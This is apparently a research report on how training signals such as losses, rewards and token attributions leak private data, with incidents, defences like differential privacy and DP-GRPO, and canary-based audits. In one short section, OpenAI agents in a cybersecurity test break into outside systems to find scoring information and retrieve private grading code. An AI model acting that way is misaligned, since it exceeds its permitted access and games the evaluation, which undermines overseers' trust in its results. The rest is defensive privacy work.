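Google Cloud lets customers adjust a multiplier on the recommended learning rate. Its documentation gives no minimum for the multiplier and does not list batch size among the settings. When Labunets and colleagues examined the platform, it accepted multipliers as low as 10⁻⁴⁵ and chose the batch size automatically. A login problem prevented them from checking again in April 2025, so it is unclear whether a customer could still isolate the loss on a single example.

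OpenAI had already raised its own minimum multiplier, from about 10⁻³¹ to 10⁻⁵, around January 2025. Labunets and colleagues were testing their attack on GPT-4 models at the time but had not reported anything to the company, and they don't know why it made the change. OpenAI still allowed batches of one example.

In its reinforcement fine-tuning service, OpenAI averages the training reward over all the responses in a step, so the average reveals little about any one response. The validation records are much more detailed, but they mostly return the customer's own material, because the customer supplied the prompts and the grader. They also put that material in one place, where someone who broke into the customer's account could find it. OpenAI has closed the service to new users, so this exposure should shrink as existing customers leave.

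Customers of Thinking Machines can write their own loss function using the log-probabilities they receive. Fireworks AI can run a text through the model and return its log-probabilities without updating the weights. Both services directly provide the log-probabilities that the researchers had to infer from Gemini's losses. This access adds no risk for a model with public weights, because a customer could download the model and calculate the same numbers. It matters more if a service offers a model whose owner keeps the weights secret.

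### Claude's judgements as rewards

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to train other companies' models on the output of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, including more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek.

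DeepSeek sometimes asked Claude to grade responses against a rubric, a list of scoring criteria. According to Anthropic, this made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 150,000 exchanges were grading requests. The exchanges also include reasoning tasks and requests for versions of politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship.

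Anthropic can count the traffic on its own service, so there is little reason to doubt that it received the requests. It is less certain who sent them and what the senders did with the answers. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, based on network addresses, request metadata, and in some cases information from other companies. It has not published the underlying records, and its account includes no response from the three companies. It also has a commercial interest and uses the case to argue for controls on chip exports.

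If the account is right, DeepSeek obtained Claude's judgements but none of its internal signals. A grade on a five-point scale provides at most 2.3 bits of information, so 150,000 grades would fit in about 44 kilobytes. A developer can still benefit from the grades without Claude's weights, either by using them directly as rewards or by training a separate reward model to imitate them. Token-level attributions would provide much more information per response, as they did in the linear example, but Anthropic does not report that anyone obtained them.

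DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Such an explanation is more generated text, not a record of the model's activations. Anthropic reports that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, but does not say how well it succeeded.

The companies also revealed information to Anthropic, because a grading request contains the response and usually the prompt and rubric. Anthropic inferred from these requests which abilities each company wanted to improve. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. Companies that have permission to use an outside provider for grading reveal similar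 details about their training.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In spring 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys from the computers that ran it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed a breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the attack. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives further details, partly from *Wired*.

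| Possible exposure or consequence | Source | Status in early April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A breach linked to LiteLLM | Mercor | Confirmed |
| Up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records | The hacking group Lapsus$ | Claimed, with samples posted online |
| Personal data of more than 40,000 people | A lawsuit against Mercor | Alleged |
| Customers' datasets and details of their projects | Reports circulating online | Unconfirmed |
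| Data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies | The Next Web | Described as possible |
| A pause in Meta's work with Mercor | The Next Web | Reported, without public comment from Meta |
| An investigation by OpenAI | OpenAI | Confirmed, with its projects continuing |

The two articles give different sources for the figure of four terabytes of data. The Next Web reports it as Mercor's finding, while Nolan attributes it to Lapsus$ and notes that Mercor did not answer specific questions about the group's claims. The samples on the group's website appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

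According to the hackers and court filings, the stolen data consists of about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database. Even if these figures are correct, they are little help in determining whether the hackers also took labelling instructions, because a rubric might take up only a few kilobytes. Meta's reported pause suggests the company was worried about its training methods, but is not proof that anyone stole them.

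The theft of a rubric would be serious because a rubric describes in plain language what a developer wants to reward. An attacker with only token-level attributions would have to infer those preferences from many examples and might get them wrong. Stolen labelled responses would also expose the training records. The confirmed facts about Mercor do not establish that the hackers obtained rubrics or labelled responses.

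### Experiment trackers and leaked keys

Some developers use MLflow, an open-source platform, to record training runs and store the resulting files. In August 2026, a serious flaw in it, CVE-2026-64849, became public. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-64849*, MLflow's default server has no login. An outsider who could reach such a server could make it fetch and return information from the owner's internal network. That information could include cloud credentials, which might give access to the developer's stored training logs.

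A researcher privately reported the flaw to the maintainers on 12 June 2026, and another found it independently two weeks later. The maintainers fixed it in version 3.15.0 and closed several remaining gaps in version 3.16.0. The original description in NIST's *CVE-2026-64849 Detail* (2026) did not mention the owner's settings. The amended version in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) adds that an outsider can exploit the flaw without credentials only if the owner has left authentication off.

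Attackers have used the flaw. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August, two days after publication. But these notices identify no victims, and there is no public evidence that the attackers took training logs.

A second flaw is closer to the risk of one user reading another's training records. According to Action1's *CVE-2026-64849*, it let a logged-in user retrieve files from another user's directory without permission to read them. In a reward-shaping pipeline, those files could include transcripts, attributions or checkpoints. Version 3.15.0 fixed this flaw too. Action1 notes that a public demonstration of the attack exists but confirms active exploitation only for the first flaw.

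Anyone who can reach a server with no login can presumably open its stored experiments through the ordinary interface, without exploiting a flaw.

Leaked access keys can expose hosted dashboards in a similar way. The security company Wiz searched GitHub for secrets belonging to the companies on Forbes's list of 50 leading AI companies. SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* reports that 65% of those with a GitHub presence had leaked verified secrets. These included keys for Hugging Face and for Weights & Biases, whose dashboards some reward trainers use.

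Wiz looked beyond the companies' current code to old versions, deleted copies, workflow logs and the personal repositories of employees and contributors. One company had leaked secrets even though it had no public repositories and only about a dozen members on GitHub. Another, with 60 public repositories and 28 members, had leaked none. Nearly half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the company or received no reply.

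According to Wiz, some of the secrets could have exposed training data or private models. The data accessible with a W&B key depends on its owner's permissions and on whether the developer logs prompts and responses. SecurityWeek does not report that anyone used a leaked key to read such material.

### AI agents looking for scoring information

OpenAI agents broke into outside systems during a cybersecurity test. After an investigation, the independent evaluator METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents had mainly been looking for information about how the test was scored. OpenAI said some agents also retrieved private grading code from its research computers. Developers therefore have to consider that the model itself may read files it has no permission to open.

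### Why reconstruction might go unnoticed

In these cases, signals and scoring material got out of deployed systems, but there is no evidence that anyone recovered training data from reward attributions. Unreported cases could exist, and reconstruction would be particularly hard to detect because someone who has copied a file of attributions can analyse it on their own computer. The developer would at most see the copying, and an employee with permission to read the file might not trigger any alert.

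Most intruders would have little reason to attempt reconstruction, because attribution logs often contain the text itself. Reconstruction would be useful mainly when a developer has deleted the text but kept the signals, or has given someone access to the signals alone. In those cases, the developer might also consider the signals safe and monitor them less closely.

The known cases became public because someone had a reason to disclose them. Academics published the Gemini attack, Anthropic announced the campaigns against Claude, and Lapsus$ advertised its claims about Mercor as part of an extortion attempt. A competitor who quietly studied a stolen log would have no reason to disclose it, so these incidents cannot be used to estimate how often reconstruction happens.

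## Defences that change the signal or the training

A developer can alter a signal before anyone reads it, or train the model so that the signal depends less on any single record. Researchers have tested altered signals mainly on image classifiers, and private reward training only on small language models. Each defence also protects a particular asset, so one that hides which records were in the training data may do nothing to stop someone from copying the model or recovering a prompt.

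### Clipping, masking and noise

Ben Hmida and colleagues developed defences against their own membership attack, which used only attributions. Ten of their 15 explanation methods have adjustable settings, so they searched for settings that leaked less. Occlusion, for example, became safer when it hid larger regions of the image. The other five methods have no such settings, so they altered the attributions in three steps. They first clipped each value to a fixed range, which removes extreme values that might reveal a training record. They then masked weak values by setting them to zero, and added random noise to the rest.

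Suppose the four tokens in a response have attributions of 4.0, 0.3, −0.1 and −2.5. Clipping them to between −2 and 2 gives 2.0, 0.3, −0.1 and −2.0. Masking values smaller than 0.2 in size changes the third to zero, and adding noise might then give 2.1, 0.2, 0.1 and −1.8. A reader can still tell that the first token raised the score and the last lowered it, but not by exactly how much.

The table gives the share of training-set members that the attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The last column is for a classifier trained with differential privacy (ε between 8 and 10) and explained in the ordinary way.

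| Explanation method and dataset | No defence | Altered explanation | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient multiplied by input, GTSRB | 46.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Deconvolution, CIFAR-100 | 48.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| SHAP, GTSRB | 28.8% | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| Integrated gradients, GTSRB | 43.5% | 15.9% | 0.4% |
| Anchors, CIFAR-10 | 45.4% | 14.2% | 41.8% |
| Anchors, CIFAR-100 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 62.3% |

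Ben Hmida and colleagues report reductions in leakage of between 46.5% and 95%, with an average loss of at most 3.3% in the explanations' utility. A method can still leak a lot after a large reduction, as integrated gradients and Anchors did.

The utility figure measures how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly, and a more stable explanation scores as more useful. The explanations became less stable in eight of the 45 combinations of method and dataset, and 3.3% is the average for those eight. Stability is a poor measure of usefulness, because an explanation that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable but uninformative. The study did not test whether people could still use the altered explanations to find a model's mistakes.

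The leakage figures may also make the defences look too effective, because the researchers chose the settings that worked best against their attack and then reported results for that same attack. A new attacker could train on altered explanations and might find clues that the original attack missed. Ben Hmida and colleagues acknowledge that their defences offer no formal guarantee.

Noise seems to have provided most of the protection. For plain gradient maps on GTSRB, noise alone reduced the share of members found from 5.5% to 0.1%, while clipping alone reduced it to 1.7%. Masking alone reduced it to zero but made the explanations more than twice as unstable.

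Private training hardly helped with Anchors, and on CIFAR-100 the attack found more members than before. The formal guarantee does not rule this out, since it allows almost any true-positive rate at ε = 10. The attack may also have partly learned to recognise which source an image came from, and private training would not remove that clue. Private training also reduced the classifiers' utility by between 2.5% and 10%, whereas altering the explanations left the classifiers unchanged.

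### Attacks that got past a defence

In *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks*, Yan and colleagues describe a way to copy a classifier without real images. A generator produces synthetic images, and the copy is trained to match both the target's predictions and its explanations for them. They also tested a defence that makes small, calculated changes to each explanation. According to Oksuz and colleagues, this changed the attack's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and 0.65 points on CIFAR-10. The altered explanations may still contain enough structure to train a copy, even if they look different to a person.

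Stronger noise can help defend against extraction. Ezzeddine and colleagues built differential privacy into a program that explains a decision by showing people the smallest change that would have altered it. Oksuz and colleagues report that copies trained with these private explanations agreed with the target model little more often than copies trained without explanations. The explanations lost some of their usefulness.

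A defence can also fail because it leaves another output unprotected. MemGuard, by Jia and colleagues, adds noise to a classifier's confidence scores to confuse a membership attack, without changing the predicted category. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that the original tests did not consider attackers who adapt to the defence. Liu, Wu and colleagues later tried their explanation-guided attack on models protected by MemGuard. The attack still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 with four explanation methods, because MemGuard had not altered the explanations.

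A reward dashboard could have the same weakness. If it rounds a response's total score to 2 but shows SCAR's exact token-level rewards of 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17, anyone can add the rewards to get 2.11. A developer therefore has to test all the values it displays together.

### Averaging out the noise

Someone who collects several copies of an attribution, each with independent noise, can remove much of the noise by averaging them, because the positive and negative errors partly cancel. Averaging n copies divides the typical error by √n, so 25 copies reduce it to a fifth.

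A dashboard could produce those 25 copies by accident if it drew new noise every time someone refreshed the page or downloaded the data. Oksuz and colleagues note that researchers often test altered outputs against a fixed attacker, who doesn't combine repeated answers. The pipeline can avoid producing extra copies by drawing the noise once, saving the noisy value and showing it every time. It should also avoid publishing several differently altered versions of the same attribution, since a reader could combine those too.

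### Separate copies for training and for people

The pipeline can compute exact attributions, use them for the update and discard them, while sending an altered copy to the dashboard. This adds no noise to the rewards used in training, where errors would change what the model learns. An engineer looking at the dashboard usually needs much less detail, perhaps only which phrases raised the reward.

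In SCAR's film review example, "moving" has a reward of +4.0 and "powerful" has +2.2. A dashboard could mark both as positive without showing the numbers. With three possible marks (positive, neutral and negative), the marks for a 1,000-token response contain at most about 1,600 bits of information, compared with 16,000 bits for rewards stored at 16-bit precision. Combining tokens into phrases would reduce the total further, much as Google's larger minimum batch size made each reported loss less specific.

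A coarse copy of the reward attributions would make it harder to solve equations for the reward model's weights or to identify a deleted token from its exact attribution. It would still show which phrases raise the reward model's score, because the engineer needs that information. It would not protect a prompt displayed beside the attributions. Researchers have not tested coarse reward attributions against an attack, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

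A defence that alters the signal also requires deleting the exact copy. If the trainer saves that copy in a debugging file, someone who obtains the file can use it instead of the altered version.

### Private reward models for preference data

The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD. The trainer computes a gradient for each record in a batch and clips it, which means shortening it to length C if it is longer than that. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The trainer then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C. Before the noise, adding or removing one record can change the sum by at most C, which is called the sensitivity.

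A trainer could apply differential privacy at several stages of a pipeline that learns from human preferences. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a private optimizer for each stage, including the reward model and the language model. If two stages use the same records, their privacy losses add up. To keep the total at ε = 8, a developer could give each stage ε = 4, which adds more noise, or train each stage on a different half of the records.

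*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) avoids this drawback by making only the reward model private. The language model's responses can depend on the preference data only through that reward model, so by post-processing they have the same privacy guarantee. This holds only if the developer does not use the preference data again in later stages.

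One approach protects the prompt, both responses and the human's choice together as one record. Many earlier methods protect only the choice. In an example from this work, a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area asks about treatment for early-onset Parkinson's disease. Hiding only which response this person preferred would leave the most sensitive information, which is in the prompt, unprotected.

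Reward models are also well suited to clipping. Cho and Sun freeze a language model and train only a final linear layer, which multiplies the model's vector summarising a response by a list of weights. If no such vector is longer than L, the gradient from one preference pair is at most 2L long. Setting the clipping threshold C to 2L therefore limits each record's influence without changing its gradient. A language model's own gradients have no such convenient limit, so clipping often changes them.

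The experiments used Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, with 32,000 pairs for training and 8,000 for testing. The private reward model, based on Gemma-2B-IT, picked the preferred response 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Two methods that trained the language model privately scored 52% to 53%, where guessing would give 50%.

This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage. For the other methods, Cho and Sun checked which response had the higher total log-probability, which tends to favour short responses. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that training privately and directly on preference pairs can perform about as well as ordinary training on several benchmarks. The private reward model's accuracy also barely changed with ε, so the frozen language model may have limited accuracy more than the noise did.

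Cho and Sun used their reward model to choose among several responses written by a public model, not to train a language model. When a user asked for a company founder's phone number, the system returned an invented number if it chose from two or four responses, and a refusal if it chose from eight or more. Training a language model with the private reward model would keep the privacy guarantee for the preference data, provided the training prompts did not come from that data.

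As with other private training, the guarantee does not protect a new user's prompt in an attribution log or stop a competitor from copying the reward model.

### DP-GRPO and the prompt as one record

In RLVR, the scorer is often a public program with no private training data. The private material is the prompt and its reference answer, which the trainer uses every time it samples responses. Zhao and colleagues' method, DP-GRPO, therefore makes the update itself private.

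In each round, the trainer selects each prompt independently with the same small probability. It samples several responses to each selected prompt, checks them, calculates their advantages and combines the results into one gradient for the prompt. It clips this gradient to a maximum length of C, sums the clipped gradients across prompts, adds noise to the sum and uses the result to update the model.

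Clipping the combined gradient for each prompt, instead of each response's gradient, greatly reduces the noise needed. Suppose each prompt has eight responses (G = 8) and the clipping limit is 1 (C = 1). If the trainer clips each response's gradient separately, removing one prompt removes eight gradients of length up to 1. These could all point in the same direction, so the sensitivity is G × C = 8. If the trainer combines the gradients before clipping, removing the prompt changes the sum by at most 1. With the noise setting that Zhao and colleagues used for their main benchmark, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 3.9 in the first case and 0.48 in the second.

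Limiting each response's gradient to length 1/8 would also reduce the sensitivity to 1, but it would distort the comparison between responses. DP-GRPO calculates the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, so if one response in eight is correct, it has an advantage of about 2.47 and each of the others has about −0.35. If the responses are otherwise similar, the correct one has seven times as much influence as each wrong one before clipping. Clipping each gradient separately to 1/8 would give all eight responses equal influence, whereas clipping the combined gradient shortens it but keeps its direction.

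Zhao and colleagues used DP-GRPO at ε = 8 to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with LoRA on about 7,000 problems each from MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions). As a control, they repeated the private training with every advantage set to zero, which removed the reward but kept the clipping and noise. They also compared DP-GRPO's improvement over the original model with that of non-private GRPO.

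| Benchmark | Control | DP-GRPO | Gain over control | Share of non-private gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.9% | 51.6% | 2.65 points | 85% |
| GSM8K | 71.1% | 74.3% | 3.24 points | 90% |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2% | 71.5% | 4.26 points | 45% |

The control's accuracy stayed close to the original model's, so the gains came from the reward. About half the gain on MATH came from putting the answer in the required format. When the researchers also accepted correct answers in other formats, the gain over the control fell to 1.34 points.

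The 85% and 90% shares are rough because each compares DP-GRPO with a single earlier run that used different training settings. The 45% figure comes from a closer comparison. Ordinary GRPO improved accuracy by 10.5 points on CommonsenseQA, compared with three or four on the mathematics benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that noise hurts performance more when a model has more to learn. If they are right, larger gains from reward training might also be harder to keep when noise is added.

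On mathematics, training with the reward made better use of the privacy budget than private supervised training on full worked solutions, which did not measurably improve the model on MATH or GSM8K at the same ε. On CommonsenseQA, where the target was a short answer, private supervised training did as well as DP-GRPO.

Reducing ε from 8 to 1 on MATH gave a much stronger privacy guarantee and lowered accuracy by only 0.57 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.19 points to a gain of 0.06. At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no membership attack on the weights can identify more than about 0.27% of members. DIBA identified 7% to 15% on unprotected models, which ε = 8 would not formally rule out. The accuracy result at ε = 1 comes from only one benchmark and one small model.

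Zhao and colleagues did not run DIBA against the private model, so nobody knows how much measurable leakage DP-GRPO removes. They did plant artificial records, called canaries, in one training run with ε of about 5 and tried to detect them. The test detected no leakage, but it was too weak to show that there was none, because the trainer would use each canary fewer than two times on average and had about a 16% chance of never using it.

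### The logs outside the guarantee

The guarantee covers the released weights, including the intermediate versions, but not the training log. The prompts, responses and rewards in the log are unprotected, and so are the response lengths, the gradients of individual prompts and any token attributions. Someone with access to the log could read everything the noise was supposed to hide.

Protecting the training log can make training harder to debug. Zhao and colleagues treated even the training loss as private and did not log it when choosing learning rates for the supervised runs. They had to rely on accuracy on a separate set of problems, and for one of the two methods that accuracy hardly differed between the learning rates they tried.

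Checkpoints, the files that let a training run resume, are another risk because they can contain the state of the run's random number generators. With such a file and the rest of the training setup, someone could regenerate the noise and subtract it from an update. Zhao and colleagues say that publishing these files would void the guarantee.

A developer could also add noise to a dashboard, but this would use up more of the privacy budget. Suppose the dashboard shows the mean reward for about 128 prompts per round, each with an average reward between 0 and 1. If the program always divides by 128, adding or removing one prompt changes the result by at most 1/128, or about 0.008. The Laplace mechanism, a standard method, adds random noise with an average size equal to that maximum change divided by ε. With ε = 0.1 per round, the noise would average about 0.08. That is three times DP-GRPO's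 improvement on MATH over the whole run, so the improvement would not be clear from any single point on the chart. By simple addition, 50 rounds would add another 5 to the total ε, although more careful accounting would give a lower figure because the trainer uses each prompt in only a few rounds.

### Shaped rewards under a per-prompt guarantee

Zhao and colleagues tested only rewards for whole responses, but their proof allows other ways of computing a prompt's gradient. The calculation may use the current model, that prompt's record and fresh random numbers, but nothing else that depends on the other private prompts. The trainer must also clip the gradient after applying the shaped rewards. The table applies these conditions to the reward methods described earlier.

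| Source of the token-level rewards | Does the per-prompt bound hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions from a fixed, public reward model | Yes | Each prompt's rewards depend only on its own responses and public weights |
| Attributions from a reward model trained on separate private preferences | Yes, for the prompts | The preference data needs its own guarantee |
| A reward model or probe trained on the same private prompts | No | Each prompt can affect the rewards for all the others |
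| Self-distillation with a frozen teacher | Yes | The reference solution is part of the prompt's record |
| Rewards normalised across several prompts | No | The average links the prompts together |
| Weights for SHAP and LIME tuned on the private prompts | No | The choice of weights depends on the private data |

Training the scorer on the private prompts could greatly increase sensitivity. Suppose a batch contains 128 prompts and each gradient is clipped to length C = 1. Removing one prompt removes a gradient of length up to 1, but it also changes the scorer. In the worst case, the other 127 gradients could all reverse direction, each changing the sum by 2, so the total change could be 255 instead of 1. The developer could first train the scorer with differential privacy, but would have to add the scorer's ε to that of the main training run.

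Normalising rewards across prompts causes a similar problem even without a trained scorer. Suppose four prompts have rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 9, and the pipeline subtracts the batch average of 3. The first three rewards become −2 and the fourth becomes 6. Without the fourth prompt, the average is 1 and the other three rewards become zero. The fourth prompt therefore determines whether the trainer penalises the other three. Clipping limits the length of those three prompts' gradients but does not remove this dependence. GRPO avoids the problem by comparing only responses to the same prompt. The other reward methods could also normalise their token rewards within each prompt.

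Software can also create hidden connections between prompts. In Zhao and colleagues' system, the program that checks answers stops after ten seconds. If other prompts slow the computer down, a correct answer might fail because the check ran out of time. The proof assumes that this does not happen, and the researchers did not measure how often it did.

The proof suits self-distillation well because its guarantee covers a problem together with its private solution, and so would limit what the released weights reveal about that pair. But the guarantee would not protect a secret that appears in every record. In OpenAI's example, every grading prompt contains Copernicus's entire internal security policy. Removing one training question would leave the policy in all the other grading prompts, so a model could satisfy the per-prompt guarantee and still learn the policy.

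## Audits and access controls for training signals

Private training protects the weights but not the log of training signals, so a developer who keeps a log needs to test what its readers could learn. One option is to plant canaries in the training data and attack the log before anyone else does, to see which signals leak most. The developer can then restrict those signals and let engineers see the rest.

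### Giving the auditor what a reader sees

Suppose a developer wants to know whether token attributions reveal which human comparisons trained a reward model. The developer writes 20,000 artificial comparisons and flips a coin to decide whether each one goes into the training data. After training, the reward model scores all 20,000, and an auditor tries to identify the ones it trained on.

The auditor should have the same access to training signals as a particular reader. A manager might see only total rewards, an engineer might also see token attributions, and an interpretability researcher might also see hidden activations. Repeating the audit for each reader, with the same canaries and the same kind of attack, measures how much each extra signal adds to the leakage.

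Differential privacy provides a common scale for these results. It limits the auditor's true-positive rate (TPR) to e^ε times the false-positive rate (FPR), plus δ. Solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If the auditor finds 5% of the included canaries while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the excluded ones, and δ is negligible, ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. If the developer had promised ε = 1 for that output, there is probably a mistake in the proof or the code. Raw attributions contain no added noise, so their true ε may be infinite. In that case, the bound measures only the leakage this attack has demonstrated.

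The auditor may also have guessed well by chance. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) allows for this by replacing the TPR with the lowest value reasonably consistent with the data and the FPR with the highest. It calculates both limits with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution. The table applies this correction to invented results for 10,000 included and 10,000 excluded canaries, with ten false positives in each row.

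| What the auditor sees | Included canaries found | Estimate of ε | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rewards | 100 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Total rewards and attributions | 500 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Total rewards, attributions and activations | 800 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

With a tenth as many canaries and the same observed rates, the bound in the second row would fall from 3.2 to 1.9, because one false positive among 1,000 excluded canaries is consistent with a true false-positive rate above 0.5%.

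### Auditing in one training run

These confidence limits assume that each canary is an independent test, but canaries can affect one another when one model trains on all of them. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a toolkit for privacy audits, notes that this also undermines bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the canaries. Training many separate models would avoid the problem, but it can take hundreds of runs.

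Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, proved that a single run can give a valid bound. Their auditor scores every canary, guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest. If training is differentially private with δ = 0, the auditor's chance of guessing any one coin flip correctly is at most

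e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

The highest probability of a correct guess, e^ε/(1 + e^ε), is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. Steinke and his co-authors showed that the auditor can do no better overall than someone whose guesses are each independently correct with that probability. If 90 of 100 guesses are correct, the estimated ε is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 1.6. With 900 of 1,000 correct, the lower bound rises to about 2.0.

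The researchers tested the audit on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries. The auditor could see the weights after every training step and insert artificial gradients. For models with proven privacy limits of ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit found lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The audit reduced the accuracy of the ε = 8 model from 78% to 76%. When the auditor could insert only images and see only the final model, the bounds became much looser as the researchers added ordinary training images. An engineer with access to checkpoints and gradients is closer to the first auditor, and a user of the released model is closer to the second.

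Part of the gap between the audited and proven values comes from the method. In an idealised calculation where the exact ε was 4.38, the best bound Steinke and colleagues could obtain was 2.68, even with 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. Later work has tried to narrow the gap. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets more information from a single run by proving that canary scores approach a normal distribution, and *Detectability without Interference* (2026) selects canaries that are easy to detect but disturb one another less.

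### Why a failed attack proves little

Differential privacy protects every record, whatever the output, against an attacker who knows all the other records. A one-run audit tests a weaker property by measuring how well an auditor with partial knowledge can identify typical records from one output. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) demonstrates the difference with three simple programs. None has a finite ε, yet a one-run audit may find almost nothing wrong with them.

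If a program publishes one training record chosen at random, an auditor who has to guess about many records does barely better than chance, because the output reveals nothing about the others. A dashboard that displays a few sampled transcripts is hard to audit this way for the same reason.

A program could publish the whole dataset with a small probability p and otherwise publish nothing. An auditor's best expected success rate would then be 1/2 + p/2, or 50.5% when p is 1%. A pipeline that saves everything to a debugging file only when a run crashes behaves this way, and an audit of a run that finished normally would miss the risk.

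Suppose a program takes one bit from each record and publishes whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knows all the bits but one can work out the missing bit exactly, while an auditor who doesn't know the others can only guess. Averages in a training log can also hide a record from the auditor but reveal it to an insider who knows the rest of the batch.

An audit can also fail because its canaries are poor. Model developers have often planted random token strings and concluded that their models memorise little. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025), Panda, Tang and colleagues tested whether better canaries would change that conclusion. They added a single secret token to the end of each of 1,000 ordinary texts and used a simple loss-based attack.

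On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attack found 4.2% of canaries at a 1% false-positive rate when the secret tokens were random. The same attack found 49.6% when each secret was a new token that appeared nowhere else in training, so a developer who tried only random tokens would have badly underestimated what the model could memorise. Real users' text does not contain such new tokens, so these canaries measure something close to the worst case. For a model with a proven ε of 4, Panda and colleagues obtained a lower bound of about 1. They described this as the first meaningful audit of language-model training in which the auditor could not train shadow models, insert gradients or see the intermediate weights.

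*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) proposes canaries that look more like real data. A language model writes them in the style of the private records, using a high sampling temperature to make unlikely words more common. The canaries contain nothing private, so engineers can read them freely. A developer can also repeat a canary many times in the training data to measure the risk to a secret that appears in several records. The secret policy in OpenAI's Copernicus example would need this kind of test.

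Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the training run that produces the final model, which tests the actual product and avoids a second run. They also test reconstruction by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and checking whether it produces the next 10. They then subtract the number of successes on canaries that were not in the training data, since a model can sometimes guess ordinary text.

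These designs need changes for RLVR, where the model writes the responses it trains on. A random question with an arbitrary answer would leave little trace, because the model would almost always fail and every advantage would be zero. A better canary is a new problem that the model sometimes solves. DIBA could serve as the attack. The auditor should also record which canaries the trainer used. Zhao and colleagues did not record this in their inconclusive test of DP-GRPO.

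### Finding the most exposed records

Canaries measure the risk to artificial records, but a developer may also want to know which real records are most exposed. The strongest membership attacks can identify them but may require hundreds of shadow models. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (Pollock, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) introduces Loss Trace Interquartile Range (LT-IQR), a method that needs much less computation. It records the model's loss on each training record after every pass through the data, then calculates the spread of the middle half of each record's losses.

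Suppose the losses on an ordinary record over five passes are 2.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The quartiles are 0.4 and 0.1, so the score, which is the difference between them, is 0.3. An unusual record might have losses of 3.0, 2.5, 1.8, 0.6 and 0.1, which give a score of 1.9. Both records end with the same loss, but the model took longer to learn the second, which suggests it had to memorise the details.

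Pollock and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a strong attack identified 2,435 of about 25,000 training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Of the 1% of images with the highest LT-IQR scores, 92% were among those the attack identified, compared with about 10% for a random selection. A developer could remove these high-scoring images or otherwise protect them. But the top 1% is only 250 images, so more than 90% of the exposed images would remain.

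Nobody appears to have tested LT-IQR on reward training. The closest equivalent in GRPO might be the change in each prompt's success rate from one pass to the next, but a run with only one or two passes would give too few values.

An intruder could also use the same loss histories to rank the records and focus on those most vulnerable to an attack on the released model. A developer can reduce this risk by calculating the scores inside the trainer, deleting the histories and keeping only a list of the most exposed records, which would still need protection.

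### Controls for each path

The right control depends on how an attacker would obtain the signal. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no single defence covers all five ways of obtaining it. The table applies their advice to a reward-shaping pipeline.

| Path | Example | Controls | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
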